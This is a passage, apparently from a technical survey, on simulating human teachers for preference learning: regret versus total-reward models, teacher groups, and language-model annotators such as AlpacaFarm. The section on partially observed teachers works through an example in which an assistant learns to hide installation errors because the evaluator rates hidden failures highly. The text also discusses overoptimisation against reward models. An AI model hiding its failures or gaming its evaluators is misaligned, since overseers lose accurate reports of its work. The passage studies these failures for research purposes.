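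## Teachers who judge by something other than total reward

SimTeacher's discounts, ties and mistakes all modify a judgment based on the rewards inside each segment. If people judge segments by something else, a simulated teacher can have a realistic error rate and still get a whole class of pairs wrong.

### Regret

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the choice depends on R(A) − R(B), the difference in total reward inside the segments. Regret also depends on V(s), the reward that an agent in state s could still collect by acting as well as possible:

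regret(A) = V(first state of A) − [R(A) + V(last state of A)].

The first term is what was within reach when the segment began. The bracket is what the agent collected plus what it can still collect. If the agent never makes a wrong move, the regret is zero. A teacher of this kind tends to choose the segment with less regret:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(B) − regret(A)])).

Take a new pair of segments that start in the same state:

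| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | 10 | 10 |
| Reward during the segment | −3 | −1 |
| Value of the last state | 9 | 2 |
| Regret | 4 | 9 |

A might show a van crossing rough ground to get close to its destination, and B a van on a smooth road that doesn't lead there. A total-reward teacher picks B 88% of the time, while a regret teacher picks A more than 99% of the time.

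The models also give different results when a task deducts one point per step until the agent reaches a goal. Every three-step clip that stops short of the goal totals −3, whether the agent is approaching the goal or moving away from it, so a total-reward teacher can't choose between such clips. The models give the same results when two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

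When outcomes are partly random, the formula above would count bad luck as regret. Knox and colleagues therefore define regret more generally as the sum over steps of V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the average value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Under this definition, buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

Because the oracle judges by total reward, its labels can't always show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. The oracle ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so its labels are the same in both cases. An error-free regret teacher prefers safety when the prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11. Knox and colleagues tested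 four combinations of prize and penalty on ten random grids each. Learning from error-free regret labels gave near-optimal policies on every grid, but learning from error-free total-reward labels failed on all ten grids for two of the combinations.

### How well regret fits human choices

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Participants gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the task. They lost one or two points for each move, gained one for a coin, and lost one for a roadblock. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

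The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. The table shows each model's average cross-entropy loss on comparisons held out from fitting, where lower is better.

| Model of the teacher | Loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
| Total reward | 0.620 |
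| Regret | 0.573 |
| Total reward, first value and last value, freely weighted | 0.548 |

Regret predicted the choices better, though neither model came close to perfect prediction. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because every answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs of clips on which the two models disagree, so the gap between the models would probably be smaller on randomly drawn clips.

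The freely weighted model shows how regret differs from people's choices. Relative to the reward inside the clip, people gave the last state almost the full weight that regret assigns it (0.94), but the first state only about half (0.53). They apparently take more account of where a clip ends than of where it starts. Suppose a third segment, C, starts in a state worth 2, earns −1 and ends in a state worth 3. The agent has acted optimally, so C has no regret, and a regret teacher chooses it over A 98% of the time. A teacher with the fitted weights would choose C over A only 55% of the time, but would still choose A over B 83% of the time.

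Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models. This suggests that correctly modeling what people based their judgments on mattered more here than adding a Mistake setting. Accidental errors could still matter in other data, because Knox and colleagues had already removed the least attentive participants from theirs.

The regret model, which described the human labels better, also led to better learning, especially when there were few labels. With 18 to 90 labels, it reached near-optimal performance more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model's average return was almost always slightly higher.

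The gap was much larger on the first 1,437 comparisons that Knox and colleagues collected. The regret model scored 0.999 and the total-reward model −12.7, on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is random driving. The difference came from how the task ends. Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so the total-reward model could not learn from these labels whether a move loses a point or earns one. If the learned reward for a move is positive, the van gets the most reward by never arriving. Including pairs in which one clip finished early solved the problem. This failure doesn't arise in tasks whose episodes all have the same length, because a constant doesn't change the best policy there.

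### Objections to the regret model

To judge regret, a person must know at least roughly what the best behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and designed their grid so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out. Regret still fitted participants' judgements better than total reward did, but these participants had learned the scoring rules and driven the van themselves. It is less clear that novices, such as the students who judged robot backflips for Cheng and colleagues, could recognise a near-optimal movement.

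The same requirement makes a regret teacher harder to program. On a small grid, the experimenter can calculate V with repeated Bellman updates. For a four-legged robot, nobody knows V exactly, so the experimenter would have to train an expert on the ground-truth reward and use its value estimates. Any errors in those estimates would become errors in the labels.

Learning is harder still, because V changes whenever the algorithm's estimate of the reward changes. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again each time by storing about 70 policies and estimating V from whichever would do best under the current estimate. This was slower than the total-reward method, and the loss fluctuated during training. It worked for a reward with six components, which is far simpler than the neural networks used in most control experiments.

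It is also uncertain whether people judge decisions or outcomes when luck is involved. The human data can't settle this because they come from a grid without chance, where the two formulas for regret are the same. Preference Transformer, a 2023 method, offers another alternative to a plain total by giving some moments in a clip more weight than others.

### The wording of the question

People might be able to judge by either rule if asked to. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to move people towards a chosen rule without changing the goal those people had learned. They used the delivery grid again and compared each group with a control group.

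| Change | People per group | Closer to total reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's total or regret | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Teach the rule, then test on the same task | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teach the rule, then test on a new task | 10 | yes | no |
| Reword the question | 9 | slightly | no significant change |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, since nobody has them in a real task. Rewording the question is the easiest change. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

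The new task was a spaceship game with different rewards. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue cancelled the effect. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained control group already followed regret more closely than the trained group followed total reward.

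In another version of the grid, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge by the outcome, including luck. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, a measure that ignores luck. Evidently, a plausible wording can push people towards a rule the researchers did not intend.

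These studies are small, with nine or ten people per group. The significance tests compare individual choices, although each person made dozens, so they do not account for how much the groups could differ by chance in who was in them. Closer agreement with a rule also did not guarantee better learning. The total-reward algorithm learned worse policies from the labels of people trained to add up rewards than from the control group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the constant-reward problem described above.

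The right simulated teacher therefore depends on what the annotators are asked. Total reward is a reasonable model of people asked about immediate outcomes, while something closer to regret better models people asked which path they prefer. Annotators' training and instructions matter too, so a simulation that matches one team's annotators may not match another's. The choice may matter less for language models now, because most of their training compares single answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the preference models largely coincide in that case. They expect the choice to matter more when annotators compare long sequences of decisions.

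### Teachers who see only part of what happened

Total-reward and regret teachers both know exactly what happened in a clip. But a person watching a video may not see how much energy a robot used, and someone reading a program's log sees only what the program recorded. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a teacher who considers everything that could have produced the visible record, assigns each possibility a probability, and averages the total rewards, weighted by probability. These averages replace the true totals in the Bradley–Terry formula.

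One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 8, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with the error hidden is worth −6, because it is harder to repair. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. (These values are for illustration only.)

The teacher compares two failed attempts. In the first, the log shows the error, and the teacher correctly values the attempt at −5. In the second, the assistant hid the failure, so the log is blank. The teacher thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant never tried (worth 0) and a 20% chance that it hid a failure (worth −6), so they value the attempt at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. With β = 1, they prefer the hidden failure 98% of the time, although it is worse. A teacher with the same β who saw everything would prefer it only 27% of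 the time. The partly informed teacher would favor the hidden failure unless they thought there was at least a five in six chance that the assistant had hidden one.

This is a systematic bias, so neither extra labels nor a filter like RIME's is likely to correct it.

The effect on the assistant's behaviour is easy to calculate. Suppose installations succeed half the time, and a success appears in the log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors:

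| Policy | True average reward | Teacher's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Do not install | 0 | −1.2 |

An algorithm that learns perfectly from this teacher will train the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better to the teacher because the teacher overestimates it more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which an agent sacrifices too much to make good work visible. For instance, it might write a long log that the user doesn't want, because the user would otherwise suspect it had done nothing.

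They prove that if what happened fully determines the visible record, a policy that is best by the teacher's estimates but not in reality must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly optimal policy that the teacher ranks lower. The teacher's estimate exceeds the true reward by the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The chosen policy has a higher estimate than the optimal one but a lower true reward, so this difference must be larger for it, which requires a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate.

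An algorithm can do better if it knows the teacher's beliefs. In four simulated settings, standard learning never found the best policy, while learning with the correct beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the labels did not contain enough information to identify the right reward. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the algorithm cannot learn separate values for those two outcomes from any number of labels. When the labels do contain enough information, slightly wrong assumptions about the teacher's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals. This is more reassuring than some of the misspecification results for demonstrations.

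In these experiments, the algorithm had access to the simulated teacher's exact choice probabilities. Real people do not calculate averages over every possible history, and Lang and colleagues suggest modelling their beliefs about a few important features instead. As evidence that the danger is practical, they cite two 2024 studies of language models (Wen et al. and Denison et al.) in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had limited information or time.

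### Scores from a teacher who only adds up rewards

Most preference-learning algorithms also assume that the teacher adds up rewards. When the simulated teacher does this, a high normalised return shows that the algorithm works if its main assumption is true. How much of that performance would remain with a human teacher depends on how that person judges instead.

If people judge by regret, the policy may survive better than the reward model. In a task without chance, a segment's regret with the sign reversed is the sum over its steps of

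r + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the state that follows s. An algorithm that adds up step-by-step rewards can therefore fit regret labels perfectly by learning this quantity in place of r. The extra terms have the same form as the harmless additions Φ in the previous section, so they leave the best policy unchanged. The reward model is still wrong in a way that could matter later. V depends on where the goal is, so if somebody moves the goal, the learned reward will keep steering the agent towards the old one.

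The cancellation is less complete for people like those in the delivery study, who gave the first state about half as much weight as the last. For them, it is nearly complete only when both clips start in the same state. Algorithms commonly request comparisons between clips from different parts of a run, which do not start in the same state.

Knox and colleagues tested mismatched teachers on 100 random grids. Each algorithm did best with labels from the teacher it assumed, but the total-reward algorithm did better with regret labels than the regret algorithm did with total-reward labels. The total-reward algorithm must therefore have been the better of the two when the simulated teacher added up rewards. With human labels, however, the regret algorithm was usually as good or better. So a benchmark whose only teacher adds up rewards would have ranked these two algorithms in the wrong order,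 even if that teacher's error rate had matched people's exactly.

Hidden information can also make a worse algorithm score higher. In the installation example, an algorithm that learned the teacher's judgments perfectly would get a return of 1.0 out of a possible 1.5, or 0.67 when normalised. An algorithm that failed to learn that the teacher favours hiding errors might get a normalised return of 1. To tell whether a low score comes from poor learning or from the teacher's poor information, the experimenter also needs to grade the policy by the teacher's own estimates, which give 3.4 for hiding errors and 1.5 for showing them.

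## Groups of teachers who differ in skill, values and availability

Preference labels usually come from many people, but most algorithms treat them as if they came from one teacher. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that well-known language-model projects did this even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. To simulate a group, an experimenter creates several teachers with different settings, then decides which teachers label each pair and how to combine their answers.

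Teachers can disagree because some make more errors, because they know about different parts of the task, or because they want different things and so have different ground-truth rewards. Suppose 100 people compare clip A, of a robot walking fast, with clip B, of one walking slowly but steadily:

| Source of disagreement | Votes (A–B) | Total | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 20 careful people: 20–0; 80 who guess: 40–40 | 60–40 | Give the careful people more weight on every pair |
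| Competence | 20 who know walking robots: 20–0; 80 who know robot arms: 40–40 | 60–40 | Ask each group about the robots it knows |
| Values | 60 who want speed: 60–0; 40 who want steadiness: 0–40 | 60–40 | Learn a reward for each group, or negotiate a compromise |

An algorithm that pools the votes learns the same reward difference in all three cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split implies that A's reward is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. When the teachers have different values, none of them has this mild preference, because each has a strong one.

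Labels from the same people on other pairs distinguish these cases. Careful people agree with one another on every subject, specialists agree only on their own subjects, and people with different values form two camps, each consistent. An algorithm can use these patterns only if the data record who gave each label. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, note that public datasets typically don't record this for items that several people labelled.

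### Accuracy and availability

In interactive reinforcement learning, an older line of research, a person advises the agent on individual actions while it learns. Griffith and colleagues' *Policy Shaping* (2013) is an early example. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated user by two percentages: accuracy, the chance that a piece of advice is right, and availability, the chance that the user gives any advice at a given step.

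They tested 36 users, varying both percentages from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. The task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to climb out. The user gave the agent a bonus of +1 for accelerating in the direction it was already moving and −1 for accelerating the opposite way. Each user trained 100 agents for 100 attempts of at most 1,000 steps.

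On average, the bonus for a correct action is

availability × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A user who is always right but speaks up only 20% of the time gives an average bonus of 0.2, the same as a user who always speaks up but is right 60% of the time. At 40% accuracy the average is negative, so the user rewards mistakes. Bignold and colleagues found the largest drop in performance at this point. A small amount of accurate advice helped a great deal, and further advice added less and less.

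In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) took the two percentages from an earlier trial with people, then halved them to create a pessimistic version. Some simulated users judged the agent's last action, and others recommended its next one. One learner used each piece of advice once, while another stored it and reused it, at first 80% of the time and then less often with each attempt. The table compares both learners with an agent that had no help, over 100 runs.

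| User | Accuracy | Availability | Advice used once | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, human values | 48% | 27% | solved the task, but not optimally | faster than no help |
| Judges, halved | 24% | 13% | failed | failed |
| Recommends, human values | 95% | 47% | faster than no help | learned almost at once |
| Recommends, halved | 47% | 24% | better than storing it | worse than using it once |

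The people in the earlier trial were right far more often when they recommended actions than when they judged them, so accuracy depends on the question as well as the person. Halving the accuracy also affects the two kinds of user differently. With three possible actions, a recommendation that is right 47% of the time still beats guessing. A yes-or-no judgment that is right 24% of the time is worse than guessing, but a learner that reversed it would be right 76% of the time. That learner would do better with this user than with one whose judgments are right 48% of the time.

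Bignold and colleagues also describe drift, in which the user's aims change during training. An experimenter could simulate drift by gradually changing the weight given to each objective, although neither study tests this.

### Areas of competence

A single accuracy figure cannot describe somebody who knows only part of a task. In another test on Mountain Car, Bignold and colleagues simulated a user who gave advice only at the bottom of the valley. Agents advised by this user ended up performing worse than agents with no help, probably because they followed the advice for too long.

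Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, introduced specialist teachers to preference learning by letting β vary with the pair of clips being compared. Each of their four simulated teachers has a β that follows a bell curve, peaking at one type of clip. (The printed formula omits the minus sign that a bell curve needs.) When a pair combines clips from two specialities, there may be no teacher who can judge it well.

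They trained PEBBLE on two tasks, with five runs for each method:

| Choice of teacher and pairs | Cartpole return | Walker return |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, uncertain pairs | 396 | 259 |
| Highest β, uncertain pairs | 756 | 890 |
| Highest β, similar clips | 580 | 950 |
| Highest β, uncertain pairs of similar clips | 794 | 939 |

Asking the best-qualified teacher clearly helped on Walker. The gain on Cartpole is less certain because the standard deviations were about 335 with either choice of teacher. Pairing similar clips avoids questions that fall between specialities, but near-identical clips can be uninformative, which may explain the lower return on Cartpole. The algorithm received each teacher's exact β for every pair. Developers would not know these values for real people, so the results measure the potential gain from estimating competence, which a practical method may not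 achieve.

### Why the most rational teacher is not always the best one to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less rational teacher can be more informative. Such a teacher's errors reveal the size of a reward gap, which the oracle's answers do not. If p is how often the teacher picks A, then for β = 1 and p = 0.73,

gap = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.

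Suppose the algorithm needs to know whether A leads by one unit or two:

| Teacher | Picks A if the gap is 1 | Picks A if the gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| β = 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| β = 10 | 99.995% | over 99.999% |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% |

A hundred answers from the β = 1 teacher would normally settle the question. The β = 0.1 teacher's answers are too close to random, and the other two teachers would almost certainly pick A every time in either case, so their answers would not distinguish the two cases. A standard measure of how much one answer reveals about the gap is β²p(1 − p), which is highest when β times the gap is about 2.4. By this measure, the most useful teacher gets the pair right about 92% of the time.

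The size of the gap between two values matters when a decision involves trade-offs. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a program recommends conferences to a student. The student values papers on applications at 8, benchmarks at 5 and theory at 1. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better choice. The order of the three topics is the same in both cases, so an oracle's comparisons of topics could not show the program which conference to recommend.

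Barnett and colleagues' algorithm keeps a probability for every possible reward. For each question, it calculates how accurate these probabilities would be, on average, after each teacher's answer, and asks the teacher who would help most. They tested it with 21 simulated teachers whose β values were spaced evenly from 0 to 4. The teachers compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. Over 100 questions, repeated for 100 rewards, the algorithm learned more accurately than always asking the most rational teacher, always asking the one with β = 1, or choosing at random. It mostly asked highly rational teachers at first, to learn which options were better, and noisier ones later, to learn how much better they were.

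Daniels-Koch and Freedman's success in choosing the teacher with the highest β does not contradict this. They compared it with choosing a teacher at random, not with choosing one for informativeness. Their formula was also meant to cap β at 1, so even their best specialists were noisy.

The method requires errors to become rarer as the gap grows. B-Pref's Mistake teacher picks the better option 90% of the time regardless of the gap, so an algorithm that treated its errors as Bradley–Terry noise would infer a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, for every pair. The method also requires each teacher's β to be known.

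Freedman and colleagues also had the algorithm decide when to ask, taking into account what it loses by asking. At each step, it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50, and it plans ahead to judge which action is worth more. In 20 tasks with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, it earned more reward than algorithms that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. When it could not choose which professor to ask, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

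The comparison probably overstates the new algorithm's advantage, because the fixed-period versions could ask only the professor with β = 0.01. Noisy teachers can be informative, but this one is far too noisy to be much use. This professor picks the better of two topics only 52% of the time, even when it is worth seven points more, and measuring a gap to within about one point would take about 40,000 answers.

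### Combining a crowd's votes

An algorithm can also ask every teacher instead of choosing one. Chhan and colleagues used B-Pref's formula to simulate crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users. For each user, they drew β between 0.1 and 10, γ between 0.98 and 1, and ε between 0 and 0.2. Most users had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people.

Every user labels every pair. Crowd-PrefRL then weights the votes with the Spectral Meta-Learner, which estimates each user's reliability without the correct answers. If a user's score is defined as 2 × accuracy − 1, a perfect user scores 1 and a random guesser scores 0. When users' errors are independent, the share of pairs on which two users agree, minus the share on which they disagree, equals the product of their scores.

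For example, users who are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time have scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The products of each pair of scores are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, which an algorithm can measure from the votes alone. It can recover the first user's score as √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8. The Spectral Meta-Learner does something similar for the whole crowd at once, using the leading eigenvector of the votes' covariance matrix as the weights. With these three scores as weights, the best user outvotes the other two together, so the combined label is right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right 83% of the time.

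The weighted labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90% of 300 simulated crowds on Walker, usually by up to four percentage points. The advantage was larger when users differed more in skill. For one 15-user crowd with an advantage of about four points, the weighted labels also produced better policies on all three tasks tested. The policies differed less for another crowd, whose weighted and majority labels were about equally accurate.

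However, collecting fifteen votes per pair takes many labels. Chhan and colleagues did not test whether spreading the same number of labels over fifteen times as many pairs would have been more useful.

### When teachers share their errors

Barnett and colleagues, Freedman and colleagues, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman sample each answer independently given the reward, the pair and β, so one teacher's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Chhan and colleagues' weights depend on the same assumption, but their own crowds violate it slightly, because most of the users are a little short-sighted and so tend to misjudge the same clips.

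Suppose 15 teachers each judge pairs of videos correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 95% of the time. Now suppose that all 15 misjudge the same fifth of the pairs, perhaps because the videos don't show the robot's energy use, and that on the other pairs each teacher is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each teacher is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more teachers cannot raise this.

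Weighting teachers by how much they agree can make the effect of a shared bias worse. If eight of fifteen teachers share a bias, they agree with one another and look reliable, while the seven careful teachers appear to be making errors. The same concern applies to AlpacaFarm's pool of 13 simulated annotators if they share a language model's biases.

### Groups with different values

Chhan and colleagues also simulated a crowd whose members had different goals. Eleven users wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. The researchers trained the robot on the average of the two rewards and had the simulated users compare its attempts. After 25,000 training steps, the voting weights separated the two groups, with a boundary near zero. In a crowd of 150 users, 110 of whom wanted the robot to run, an automatic clustering method found both groups, and combining the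 votes within each group gave almost error-free labels.

After 100,000 steps, the data no longer showed two separate groups of teachers. The robot had learned to combine running and jumping, so attempts that were good by one group's standards were usually good by the other's. An experimenter who looked only at these clips could wrongly conclude that all the teachers wanted the same thing. The disagreement might return if a later change to the robot forced a choice between running and jumping.

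A weight below zero turns a vote into support for the other option. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) deliberately allows such weights. It replaces β with a separate trust value for each teacher, which multiplies the reward gap. This value becomes positive for reliable teachers, shrinks towards zero for those who guess and turns negative for those who are consistently wrong. The teachers can label entirely different pairs, so they don't all have to label each one.

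The labels alone are not enough to determine which side is right, because reversing the reward and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged. The algorithm starts with a reward of zero and weights all teachers equally, so the larger side determines the direction of the learned reward. In synthetic tests where reliable teachers were in the majority, the algorithm found the correct direction about 99% of the time. If reliable teachers were outnumbered, it could learn the reverse of the intended behaviour.

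Reversing labels makes sense if someone has confused the two answer buttons. But a person who sincerely wants the opposite result can give the same labels, and reversing them would count that person as supporting what they oppose. In the 60–40 example, labels from the 40 people who want steadiness could become extra evidence for speed. The paper also describes a recent method, PrefMoE, that learns several reward models and mixes them according to the behaviour in a clip, so it does not have to fit one reward to all the labels.

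A simulation with several groups also needs more than one measure of performance. Suppose policy X achieves a normalised return of 0.9 for the 11 runners and 0.2 for the 4 jumpers, while policy Y achieves 0.6 for both. X has the better average per person, 0.71 against 0.6, but Y is much better for the worse-off group. Freedman and colleagues leave the choice between such standards to social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. An experimenter has to make that choice before using the simulation to rank algorithms.

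## Language models as simulated annotators

Texts have no built-in scoring rule, so a program that compares them needs another source of judgments. Researchers have mainly used either a reward model trained on human comparisons or a general-purpose language model instructed to pick the better text.

### A reward model in place of a person

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of a human annotator. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models. Because the large model could score any answer, they could treat its scores as the true result and track them throughout the optimisation.

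The score from the small reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell. Past a certain point, further gains on the learned reward model make the true result worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so a teacher that picks the higher-scoring answer is as consistent as the oracle. Later work added random label noise to make the teacher more like a person. The noisy labels still reflect a single set of preferences, rather than the many found in a crowd of annotators.

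### How AlpacaFarm imitates a crowd

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm's annotators by prompting language models. Each annotator receives an instruction and two answers, and chooses one of the answers. Of the 13 annotators, five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differ in format and in the number of worked examples. One GPT-4 annotator is prompted to prefer long answers, and another to prefer short ones. All 13 sample their replies with some randomness, so an annotator can choose differently when it sees the same pair again.

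The language models tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the program shuffles the order. The annotator still picks the first answer too often, but each of the two answers is equally likely to come first, so the systematic bias becomes random error.

When the program produces training labels, it also replaces half of the choices with a coin toss, which amounts to flipping 25% of the labels. This halves the cost, because the coin-toss pairs are never sent to a language model. A thousand training labels cost $6, compared with $12 without the coin tosses and $300 from crowdworkers. AlpacaFarm does not flip labels when it evaluates finished models, since uniform flips would not change which model wins more often.

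Without flips, the pool's labels agree with people 65% of the time, almost the same rate as another person's labels. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. By the flip formula given earlier, flipping 25% of labels halves the agreement rate's distance from 50%, so the training labels should agree with the human majority only about 57.5% of the time. Dubois and colleagues accept this because the flips favour neither answer.

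They also wanted the simulated annotators to disagree with one another as much as people do. To measure this, they checked how often a new label contradicted the majority of three labels from the same source:

| Source of labels | Share that contradict the majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 annotators, no flips (grading) | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| 13 annotators, 25% flips (training) | 0.43 |
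| Coin toss, for comparison | 0.50 |

The human figure of 0.35 is about halfway between the pool's measured values of 0.26 without flips and 0.43 with 25% flips, so a lower flip rate would have matched people better. Both measured values match what would be expected if every pair split the pool 80–20. On that assumption, a flip rate of about 12% would reproduce the human figure.

Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation among the four they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%). By the same rough calculation, 17.5% would have given a variability of 0.39, which is closer to people's than the variability at 25%.

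### Ranking agreement

All the methods in AlpacaFarm start from the same model, LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. Each method then uses comparisons between answers to another 10,000 instructions. The score is a win rate, the percentage of 805 test instructions on which annotators prefer the model's answer to Davinci003's.

The table's simulated column shows results for models when simulated annotators both taught and graded them, and the human column shows results when people did both.

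| Method | What it does with the comparisons | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | Writes 1,024 answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | Trains on answers that the reward model has picked out in this way | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME | Trains on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
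| Starting model | Nothing | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Ten models have both figures, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. Four of the ten are models that Dubois and colleagues did not train, such as GPT-4 and an unmodified LLaMA. These four differ so much in quality that almost any grader would rank most of them correctly. The correlation for the other six is 0.94.

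That leaves six models, two of which never learned from comparisons. The evidence about preference learning therefore comes from the other four methods, which ranked in the same order both times. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so the result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.98 suggests.

The simulation also shrank some important differences. PPO led best-of-1024 by 4.4 points with human labels but by only 1.8 points in simulation, where each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Binary FeedME looked harmless in simulation, but with human labels it lowered the starting model's score by more than six points.

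Two other methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, did badly in simulation, so people never graded them. People did not grade direct preference optimisation either, although it tied with PPO in simulation. The study therefore cannot show whether methods that do badly in simulation would have worked well with human labels. Discarding a good method because of its simulated results is probably the worst mistake a developer could make with the simulator.

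Settings transferred less well than rankings. PPO includes a penalty for diverging from the starting model, and the best strength for this penalty was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. A developer who picks a method in AlpacaFarm would have to tune it again on human data.

### Overoptimisation appears when the labels are noisy

The main argument for adding noise to simulated labels is that they then behaved like human labels when Dubois and colleagues optimised harder. With both kinds of label, the win rate rose and then fell. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of 390 steps in both cases. Best-of-n worked best with about 16 answers. With human labels, best-of-16 won 51% of comparisons and best-of-1024 won 50.7%, so generating 64 times as many answers did not raise the win rate.

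The single GPT-4 annotator agreed with people at least as well as the pool did, but with its labels the win rate kept rising instead of declining. Best-of-1024 also finished well above PPO, the reverse of their ranking with human feedback. A developer who relied on this annotator would have chosen the wrong method and optimised for too long.

Dubois and colleagues used best-of-n to test the effects of the flips and the pool separately. The two versions without flips kept improving as n increased. Flips caused most of the overoptimisation, which was strongest when they were combined with the full pool.

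An error in the reward model can make the result worse. Suppose, for example, that the quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. One answer in a hundred has a true quality of −1 and a flaw that makes the reward model rank it above every ordinary answer.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
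|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.4 |
| 128 | 72% | 0.0 |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | −1.0 |

The reward model mostly picks good answers when it has a few to choose from, but almost always picks a flawed one when it has a thousand. The score it assigns to its pick rises as the number of answers grows.

Random flips can create such errors because some features of answers are rare. If a flaw determines the label in only three pairs, flipping labels at a rate of 25% has a 16% chance of reversing at least two of them, and the reward model may then learn to reward the flaw. This cannot happen without flips. Dubois and colleagues offer a more general version of this explanation, which is that variable labels make the reward model less accurate.

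The researchers chose the flip rate to produce overoptimisation, so finding overoptimisation in the simulation is not independent evidence that the simulation works. The rate probably also helped PPO rank above best-of-1024, so the ranking result is not fully independent either.

The other weakness is that GPT-4 graded models trained on its own labels. If those models were exploiting a bias peculiar to GPT-4, its grades would keep rising even after people started to find the answers worse. Testing the components separately shows that noise causes a decline, but it doesn't show that human judges would see no decline in models trained on clean GPT-4 labels.

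### The more realistic simulator trained a worse model

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge models trained on simulated labels, without any retraining on human ones:

| Source of PPO's training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
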